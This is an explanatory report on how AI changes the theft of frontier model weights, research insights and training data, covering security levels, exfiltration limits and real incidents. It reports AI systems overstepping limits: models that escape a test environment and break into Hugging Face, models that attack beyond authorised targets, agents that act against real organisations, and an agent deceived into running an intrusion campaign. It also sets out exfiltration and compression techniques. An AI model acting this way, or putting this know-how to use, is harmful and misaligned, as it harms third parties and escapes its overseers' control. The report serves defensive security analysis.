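In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack at scale. It had detected the campaign that September, and it attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group working for the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the operators built a control system around Anthropic's coding agent and told the model it was doing defensive testing. The AI scouted networks, exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data. It did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, across about thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

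If that estimate is right, people did a tenth to a fifth of the work, and the same staff could in principle have handled five to ten times as many targets. In practice, they had to check the model's output, because it exaggerated findings and sometimes included invented ones. Only a small number of the intrusion attempts succeeded.

The attackers' tools were ordinary and mostly open source. AI added speed and volume, but in the campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski review, attackers got in through familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. This supports the worry about trailing-edge companies more than the worry about leading AI developers. However, this evidence reflects the situation in 2025. By late 2026, models were finding and exploiting zero-days in tests, and Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* mentions that Google had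 disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day attack developed by AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI in both attack and defense began as an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its strongest models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Woodward and Rogoyski object to headlines about AI "going rogue". They argue that the models were pursuing the goal they had been given, and they blame the people who switched off safeguards without securing the environment.

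According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and spread through several of the company's internal computing clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and its published software was clean. When it published the disclosure, the company did not know who was responsible and was still checking whether customers' data had been affected.

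AI helped Hugging Face detect the break-in and investigate it. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system connected the signals that revealed the break-in. AI agents then analyzed a record of more than 17,000 events, some of them meant to mislead. They reconstructed what the intruder had done, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

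Hugging Face first tried to do that analysis with leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The work requires giving the model large amounts of real attack code, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

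Filters stop many would-be attackers. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any attack. But the July intruder was not bound by such filters, and the victim, which was, lost time during an emergency. The developers' main response is to approve defenders in advance. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains, for example, that the company offers its strongest cyber model to organisations it has vetted. That helps a company that applied before it was attacked. Hugging Face itself advises having a capable model ready to run in-house.

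The break-in is stronger evidence about theft than a test on any simulated network. Hugging Face is a real technology company with working detection, and AI agents still reached its internal data. The company detected the intrusion within days, and has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. We can't tell from one intrusion how often such attempts fail, or how the same agents would have fared against a company that guards its files more closely.

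OpenAI has since tested whether its models go beyond an authorised target when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI had its own accident that year, when agents in a routine cyber test took sustained action against real people and organisations. So an AI developer has to consider that its agents might break into someone's systems, including a competitor's, without anyone ordering a theft.

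### The cases nobody reports

Public cases are a poor sample of actual intrusions. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service, where it could see their activity. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company would have had a record. The Hugging Face case came to light because the victim was watching and the intruder took many thousands of actions in a few days. A slower intruder would have given the alert system fewer events to connect.

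The known cases also come from organisations that chose to publish them. Victims often prefer not to disclose attacks, and AI developers have mixed motives for doing so. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a warning about a model's dangerous skills also advertises the model. Anthropic and OpenAI described real events, but outsiders have seen only part of the evidence, and the figure of 80 to 90 per cent is Anthropic's own estimate.

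These gaps make it hard to say how much theft AI has already caused. A rise in reported cases could mean more attacks, better detection or more disclosure by victims. A year with few reports could mean that defences held or that intruders got better at hiding. Undetected theft is hard to rule out because copying a file leaves the original in place.

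## How hard is it to steal a frontier model's weights, and does AI make it easier?

To steal a frontier model's weights, a thief has to get into the developer's network, reach a machine that holds the file, and move a terabyte or more of data out before anyone stops the transfer. AI has made the first two steps easier but has helped less with the third, which is hard because the file is so large.

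### Thirty-eight methods and five kinds of attacker

The standard reference, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials. It lists 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using someone else's credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing security altogether, for instance by finding a less well-guarded copy of the weights. Another covers attacks specific to AI systems. The rest are eavesdropping and other access to closed networks, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, and some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives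 an outsider remote control of a device.

RAND then asked the experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation. The imagined victim was an average technology company with basic security. A method counted as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if other obstacles remained, so a high score doesn't mean that the attacker could steal the weights from a well-guarded AI developer. The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about what states can do, especially about access to zero-days in bulk and about reading secrets from a machine's electrical emissions. They judged eight of the 38 methods to be out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones, so a company that prepares only for criminals could easily remain vulnerable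 to those eight.

Each security level is the protection a developer needs against one of the five classes. RAND also listed measures for each level, and the table gives a few of them.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Standard commercial security products, login with more than a password |
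| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, a log of all sensitive access, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, special hardware for every outside connection |
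| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Weights on a fully isolated network, except those serving customers |

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a thief has an even chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 per cent at SL3, 6 per cent at SL4 and 0.4 per cent at SL5. If AI raises the thief's chance at each layer to 70 per cent, the figures become 49, 24 and 6 per cent. The thief's overall chance about doubles at SL3 but becomes about 15 times higher at SL5, because the gain multiplies with each layer. These figures assume that the layers are independent. If one administrator's account opens four of them, a thief who steals that account gets through all four.

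### Getting in and finding the file

An intruder can start with a system far removed from the one that stores the weights. According to RAND, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch came out. AI makes it easier to look for such openings among a developer's staff and suppliers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's models from December 2025 to August 2026, emphasizes the speed and breadth that attackers gain at every stage, with fewer resources, more than AI-written exploits.

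RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, when RAND expected the attackers at SL4, mostly states, to have large numbers of zero-days. In the 2026 tests, models found zero-days in ordinary products, so a criminal group may now have a supply that used to require an intelligence agency. AI probably helps the strongest states less, because they already employ the specialists and can reuse tools they have paid for.

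Once inside, the thief has to find the weights and gain read access to them. Much of this work is collecting passwords and moving from machine to machine, which AI agents did well on AISI's simulated networks. The developer can make it harder by keeping few copies of the weights and limiting who can access them. Some of RAND's experts thought the number of people with access had to fall to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. Researchers can do much of their work through software that runs the model without giving them the file, which makes strict limits more practical.

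AI helps defenders here too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan to collect logs of all critical development work, more than any human team could read, and have AI search them for intruders and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. False alarms remain a problem, but decoys produce few of them because nobody has a legitimate reason to open a fake file. Anthropic (2026) included fake weights in a list of planned controls that it first published in 2024.

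Confidential computing also protects weights by keeping them encrypted except inside a secure part of the chip that is using them, so an intruder who takes over the rest of the computer gets only scrambled data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. It still ranked fourth among the most important tasks in AI security in *AI Security Priorities* by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), who consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research. Research into AI that writes more secure code ranked fifth.

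### Moving 1.4 terabytes

A model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits per weight, a compact form that a developer might use to run it cheaply. Transferring that file takes about 3 hours at 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, and about 130 days at 1 megabit per second.

A developer can protect its weights by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends a limit that still allows the weights to be copied for backups, but slowly enough that staff could detect and stop a theft. The limit works regardless of how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that. When hardware enforces the limit, even an intruder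 who controls every computer behind it can't send data faster. Better hacking tools don't change that unless they can bypass the hardware.

However, the thief can shrink the file. Companies compress models to run them cheaply, which limits how much they can compress them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, dropped that limit, because a thief can repair a damaged copy later with some extra training. They compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on about 0.01 per cent as much text as its makers had used. Its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by only 1.6 per cent. At 1.15 bits per weight, the 1.4-terabyte file would shrink to 0.4 terabytes.

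Brown and colleagues also give a formula for the thief's chance of going unnoticed. If the guard has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief completes a T-day transfer unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. The table uses an invented figure of 2 per cent for p.

| Outgoing rate | Time for 1.4 TB | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Time for 0.4 TB | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
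| 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours | Over 99% | 54 minutes | Over 99% |
| 10 megabits per second | 13 days | 77% | 4 days | 93% |
| 1 megabit per second | 130 days | 7% | 37 days | 47% |
| 100 kilobits per second | 3.5 years | Almost none | 1 year | 0.05% |

Compression makes the most difference in the middle of the table. With a limit of 1 megabit per second, compressing the weights by a factor of three and a half raises the chance of a successful theft from near zero to almost 50%, but the guard can cancel that gain by cutting the limit by the same factor.

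A frontier model may not compress as well as the small one did. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 7 billion weights to about 1.5 bits per weight and gave it a twentieth of the retraining, it scored 48.5 per cent on the knowledge test, where guessing gives 25. They suggest that larger models may compress even further. But for the largest model they examined, they measured only how closely the restored weights matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of the restored model.

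The assumption of a fixed daily risk matters more, because a thief who sends less data each day may also be harder to notice. If halving the rate halves the daily risk, going slower does not make the theft riskier overall. The chance of success is 7 per cent for both 130 days at a 2 per cent daily risk and 260 days at 1 per cent. But a slower theft yields an older model. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, so after 130 days the thief might hold a model little better than one that anybody could download.

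A developer that sells its model can't limit its total traffic to 1 megabit per second. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, about 30 kilobytes. A hundred million such users would receive 3 terabytes a day, twice the size of the file. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1 per cent of that traffic would need 47 days to take the whole file. This may be why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial solution. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer that compresses its answers can set a tighter limit without cutting off customers.

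None of this stops an insider who can plug in a drive. Copying 1.4 terabytes to a pocket-sized drive at 1 gigabyte per second takes 23 minutes. An insider with the right job could also raise the limit or pass off the theft as a backup, and can wait years for a good moment. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. The usual protection is requiring two people for any sensitive operation, so that the thief needs an accomplice. AI can look for unusual behaviour in the logs, but an insider who copies files as part of the job may not look unusual.

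### What the developers promise

The companies' published policies name the attackers that each developer means to stop, but outsiders have little way of checking whether it could.

Anthropic announced stronger protections that May in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They are mainly meant to stop attackers other than states, and they include limits on outgoing traffic and a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. Anthropic narrowed their scope the same month. According to Anthropic's change log, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers. The revised version excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, who are the people a traffic limit is least able to stop.

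The policy version that took effect in July 2026 keeps these protections or better ones. For AI that could automate the work of AI researchers, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4, but it doesn't commit to doing so alone. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains the company's reasoning that a developer taking on such burdens by itself might fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic has made some commitments of its own, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that by April 2026 it had begun two research projects on unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers. The company also aims to complete most of a long list of ordinary improvements by July 2027.

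Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, ties RAND's security levels to what a model can do. It adopts the levels' goals but lets the company choose how to meet them.

| If a model can | Google DeepMind recommends |
|---|---|
| Greatly help with severe cyber attacks | "Level 2+": SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states |
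| Substantially speed up AI progress | Level 3 |
| Replace any team of Google's AI researchers at similar cost | Level 4, provided the whole field adopts it |

The first row is surprising, because Google DeepMind accepts that states might want such a model. It argues that automated defence would limit the harm after a theft and that stronger security would slow innovation too much. This reasoning is about harm to society, but a company worried about its lead would also count what a rival gains from the theft. The framework lets Google DeepMind accept less than the recommended level if its security matches that of similar models elsewhere, although the company notes that its actual security may often exceed the minimum. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

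Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of that first row because it sets no threshold for hacking ability (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), even though cyber risk drove more of the changes in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report than anything else. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, which is one of twelve such policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

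### Could a developer keep out a determined state?

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

A non-profit task force has since tried to work out what SL5 would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for defending against an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who have years to work, up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The first draft turns RAND's general measures into specifications, starting with the measures that take longest to build.

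Under the draft, models would be developed and trained on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves" inside that network, each in a single building. The enclaves would run only code that the developer had tested and signed. Hardware would limit how much data could leave each enclave, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. Shielding would keep electromagnetic signals inside the building, and two cleared people would have to be present at all times.

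The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Parts of the plan depend on suppliers. For instance, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for protections that, under the draft, should be built into the AI chip itself. SL5 would also slow developers down. They may be unable to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange too much data on physical drives.

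A bigger limitation is that nothing on the network is open to the public. This suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. But a company that wants to sell the same model has to run copies where customers can reach them. RAND made an exception for such copies in its SL5 measures and called for more research into how to protect them.

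One reason to doubt that SL5 is attainable is that past attacks have succeeded against American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. A private company also can't investigate its staff the way a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting would be enough. Gekker and colleagues argue that the threat from states exceeds what any single company can handle, and the leaders they consulted put a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first on their list. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring the firm business.

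One reason for optimism is that weights are unusually easy to guard for something so valuable. They form one large file, few people need to read it directly, and a hardware limit can keep working after other defences have failed. Security could also count as "state-proof" if a top-priority operation would probably fail for two years, because the weights would be badly out of date by then. By that standard, SL5 looks attainable for a model that stays inside the developer's own buildings, but much less so for one on sale to millions of people.

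The difference between SL4 and SL5 would matter most for a model that could speed up AI research, since a state might well make stealing it a top priority. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI developers need to get right, therefore argues that SL4 would be insufficient, because it can be expected to withstand routine state operations but not the most determined ones. Such a model would also be an insider risk. Like Withers, Thiergart and colleagues count the model itself among the possible insiders, but they leave specific protections against this to later drafts.

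### The record so far

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, or arguably two, citing models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Intruders had also taken other things from AI companies, including emails from Microsoft. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face reported that datasets and credentials were exposed, but did not report the exposure of any secret weights.

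The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none took place. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by such attackers go undiscovered for years. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to use it quietly, and victims often prefer silence too. Anthropic (2026) has proposed rules under which the theft of a covered model's weights would count as a "critical safety incident". Brown and colleagues recommend hiding a watermark in the weights, which would help an owner prove where a stolen copy came from, but only if the owner could examine the copy.

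Suppose someone thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights by the end of 2025. If only one such theft in ten would have become public by then, the absence of any confirmed case should lower that estimate to about 18 per cent. If nine in ten would have become public, it should fall to about 2 per cent. The higher disclosure rate fits criminals better than states, because criminals would probably have tried to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and either would have been hard to keep quiet.

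## How exposed are code, research ideas and training data?

A limit on outgoing traffic protects model weights because the file is so large, but it does little to protect smaller files. At 1 megabit per second, a 1.4-terabyte model takes about 130 days to leave a network, while 10 gigabytes of source code takes about 22 hours and the text of a 50-page research memo takes about a second. An employee who remembers the memo's main point can also pass it on without using the network.

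### Where an idea is kept

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its study of model weights, examines how a developer could protect its techniques and design know-how. It divides these insights into three groups. The first improves training itself and includes the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The second improves a model after its main training and includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model using people's ratings of answers. The third makes a finished model cheaper to run or better at answering. The report counts a new way of selecting data as an insight, but not the raw datasets.

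A developer can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but a research insight is usually recorded or known in several places. A recipe for training a model may be in the code, in a planning document, on a slide and in the heads of the people who worked it out. A thief can copy the code, steal the document or persuade one of those people to talk, so protecting only one of these sources is not enough.

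How hard an insight is to protect depends on how complex it is, how many employees need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can work it out from the product. For example, competitors could see the idea of a "reasoning" model as soon as a company sold one, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A custom training system may have tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes it awkward to steal. The central idea of the transformer was worth far more than most such systems, but someone could have leaked it in a phone call.

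A stolen insight has no effect until the thief trains a model with it, but it can improve that model and every later one. If a rival had stolen reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it, the rival could have made each of its language models much more useful.

### Forty-four methods, and the people who talk

RAND listed 38 methods of attack for weights and 44 for insights, in the same nine categories. Five of the six additions have little to do with computers: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, coaxing employees into revealing things, and exploiting former employees. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away.

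Twenty specialists in AI research and security took part in the study, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They rated several methods as feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000. These methods, which all depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill, included using exposed passwords, finding badly configured systems, deceiving staff and tampering with open-source software that developers use.

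The specialists worried most about human intelligence, which here includes bribery, spying and unintentional leaks by employees. A researcher at a conference might mention that a promising approach didn't work, which could save a competitor months of experiments. Security systems don't detect such leaks, and better hacking tools make little difference to them.

Listening devices also matter more for ideas than for weights, because people discuss ideas in meetings, while a model's weights are too numerous to read aloud. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), some former employees were not surprised, and five people said that some staff had raised security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022.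 Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that those concerns included access to code and research documents. OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems.

An intruder got into an OpenAI employee discussion forum in 2023. The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023* reports that the company did not announce the breach because the intruder took no customer data. A company that announces only breaches of customer data could have its best ideas stolen without disclosing the theft.

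AI tools can leak insights too. A coding assistant is most useful when it can read all of a company's code, but it may then show employees material from projects they don't have permission to see. Anyone who takes over an employee's account may see the same material.

### Dividing up the secrets

The main remedy in the RAND study is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person and system can reach only part of it. Suppose everyone who knows a technique has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is 63 per cent if 1,000 people know the technique, but 3 per cent if only 30 do.

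Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. The levels use the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights, from amateurs to the most capable states. Compartmentalization gets stricter at each level from ISL2 upwards.

| Level | How the developer divides its secrets | Some other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Ordinary access controls only | Software that detects intruders |
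| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it | Encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, with lists of who may enter and software that enforces them | No personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, so that an administrator of one can't read another | Soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel, no AI coding assistants that run outside the company |
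| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments | Security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

These measures add to those for weights. A developer could aim for SL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its insights if it thought a thief was more likely to target the weights.

The first two levels add little burden and resemble good practice in any industry. At ISL3 employees start to notice the restrictions, and at the top two levels the developer has to reorganise its work around them. Strict compartments prevent researchers from combining ideas from different projects, which is often how they make progress. Protecting weights causes a milder version of this problem, because researchers can use a model without being able to copy the file, whereas they have to know an idea to use it.

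The specialists largely agreed on what the strictest measures would achieve and cost, but disagreed about whether they were worth it. Most of those from intelligence agencies considered measures such as soundproofing essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the benefits would justify the expense.

Deadlines can get in the way of even basic precautions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives months before the company's models escaped from a test and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time.

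### Three researchers in OpenAI's code

In July 2026 three security researchers at the start-up Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude models to get into OpenAI's internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They wanted to find flaws and report them, and they described the operation in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026).

The researchers started with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. That software uses an open-source tool for processing images. On 23 July the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the copy of the tool that came with Discourse, and the model found that the copy lacked some security fixes. The tool's makers had corrected the fault the year before but had not marked the change as a security fix, so it never reached the version on the forum.

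The researchers then needed code to exploit the fault. *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛* (张), a Chinese account of The Wall Street Journal's reporting, says they used a special version of Opus 4.8 for qualified security professionals, and that its first attempt failed. The code worked on Hacktron's own copy of the forum, but a standard defence on the real one stopped it, according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which quickly found a way past the defence. By 6:00 UTC on 25 July the researchers controlled the forum.

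Control of this help forum was unusually useful to someone after AI secrets, because people can sign in to it with their OpenAI accounts. A second flaw, in OpenAI's own login system, meant that the digital passes it held also worked on ChatGPT. Some of them belonged to OpenAI employees. One employee had connected an account to the company's code, so the researchers could reach the repository through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

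To prove it, they had Codex propose a harmless change to a documentation file. The proposal was number 1,186,742, which gives some idea of how much work the repository holds. They stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC, at most ten and a half hours after they first got into the forum.

Deutscher dates these events to June, which can't be right. Hacktron's own timeline puts them in July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is dated 24 July.

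People familiar with the repository told The Wall Street Journal that it contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", including code that makes its models faster and more efficient, but no model weights. OpenAI's review found only "limited" reading of code and of information about the repository. Hacktron's researchers held back once they realised the files might be sensitive, but an intruder who wanted the secrets would have kept reading.

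### OpenAI's response

OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49 UTC, about 14 hours after the researchers sent their first report. That is fast compared with the weeks or months many companies take to install a patch. But the researchers proposed their change to the code several hours after sending the report and several hours before the fix. A thief would have had longer, because they would not have reported the problem to OpenAI.

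OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. It said the payment was for the flaw in its own login system, and that its reward programme explicitly excluded tests on the forum. According to *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (吕, 2026), the company also restricted what the forum's login passes can do and cancelled the affected ones.

The break-in came about two weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. After the two incidents, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they found and fixed several serious problems. OpenAI is now working with Hacktron to find more, according to a notice above Pedhapati's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face* on the start-up's website.

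### How much was Claude's doing?

Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, objects to headlines that gave the AI most of the credit. People chose the target and noticed that the forum handled certain images unusually. A patch already existed for the flaw in the image tool, and OpenAI's login system turned a break-in at the forum into access to the company's code.

Trent is right that the login flaw caused most of the damage. But the researchers could use it only after taking over the forum, which required working attack code. One model failed to produce that code, and the next model succeeded about a day later. A first-rate specialist might also have managed it. Joshua Saxe, a security executive whom 张 quotes, says that until 2025 only a few thousand people in the world had the expertise to find flaws like these. So AI probably helped mainly by giving a small team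 quick access to scarce skill.

The 72 hours do not include all of the work. rootxharsh and colleagues had begun studying leading AI companies a few months earlier, and they knew from past experience that Discourse was a hard target, so they looked for a weak component. Even with that preparation, their effort was far smaller than a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency, which RAND expects to involve about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million.

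Vetting would not reliably keep such tools from criminals. 张 reports that the security company ThreatDown found online forums where AI accounts similar to the ones Hacktron used were on sale for as little as $800.

### Suppliers and insiders

AI developers buy much of their specialised training data from other companies. One supplier, Mercor, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to write examples and grade models' answers. Mercor suffered a breach in March 2026, and extortionists claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of data. The figure comes only from the extortionists, who gain by exaggerating. If it is accurate, they took nearly three times as much data as a compact copy of a model with 2.8 trillion weights would hold.

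A rival could benefit from examples like these even without training on them, because they show which skills a developer is trying to teach its models and how it judges their answers. One supplier may work for several competing developers, so a single theft could expose the plans of all of them.

Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the first to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. The group took billing information and digital keys that give access to other systems. In the second breach, intruders attacked an outside cloud provider and used it to reach the Fireworks development machines it hosted. They obtained datasets, other AI-related data and internal company data.

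The stolen material reportedly included incomplete model weights. Fireworks runs open-weight models for customers, so the weights may not have come from a leading developer's secret model. An incomplete model also may not work without further training.

The breach also put other companies' customers at risk. The software company Notion used Fireworks for one of its features, and it learned in November that the intruders might have accessed its customers' data. Those customers relied on the cloud provider's security through Notion and Fireworks, though probably few of them knew it.

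The thieves may not have wanted AI secrets. Fireworks links its breaches to a wider wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen keys to run AI models at the victim's expense. Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen this cost a victim more than $100,000 in a day. Still, criminals who come across valuable datasets can sell them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect thieves who lack the resources to use a stolen insight to sell it too.

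Hackers also stole source code from the French developer Mistral in May 2026. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so its code and methods make up a larger share of its secrets.

The clearest case of theft for a rival's benefit involved no hacking. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had uploaded confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal cloud account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Ding began copying the files in 2022, before AI could have been much help, and already had access to them as an employee.

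| Case | What the intruder took or reached | Who did it | Was AI used? | Is a rival known to have gained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, from 2022 | Files on AI chips and data-centre software | An employee | No sign of it | No, though Ding had started a company in China |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Employee discussion forum | A hacker | None documented | No |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Company data; 4 terabytes, according to the extortionists | Extortionists | None documented | No |
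| Mistral, May 2026 | Source code | Hackers | None documented | No |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Access to the internal code repository; limited reading of code | Hacktron's researchers | Yes, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | No; the researchers reported the flaws |
| Fireworks, October 2026 | Digital keys, billing information, datasets and, reportedly, incomplete weights | Criminals | None documented | No |

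At least four of the six cases involved a supplier or an insider. Even if OpenAI had guarded its own servers perfectly, its forum could still have been running an outdated image tool. A leading developer can require its suppliers to meet certain standards, but it can't inspect every component they use. It could also extend compartmentalisation to its suppliers by giving each one less data, so that one breach exposes less.

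AI's role is clear only in the Hacktron case and the Hugging Face intrusion. The other attackers may also have used AI, even where the table is blank. A victim can usually see which machines an intruder reached and what left the network, but may not be able to tell whether AI was involved, because code written by a model can look much like code written by a person. Investigators know about Claude's role at OpenAI because the people who used it wrote an article about it.

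The last column is even harder to fill in because an idea, unlike a stolen weights file, can't carry a hidden mark that identifies its owner. If a competitor's next model uses the same training method, the developer may not be able to tell whether the competitor stole it, heard about it from a former employee or thought of it independently.

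## Can a rival copy a model without breaking in?

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, using a method called distillation. It asks the model a great many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. The rival doesn't need the original model's weights or code, only the answers, which the developer sends to every paying customer.

### Training on another model's answers

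Suppose a developer wants its model to write better programs. It sends a million programming problems to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves each answer along with any reasoning the teacher shows. It then runs the programs and throws away those that fail. If the teacher solved 60 per cent of the problems, 600,000 good examples remain. The developer trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

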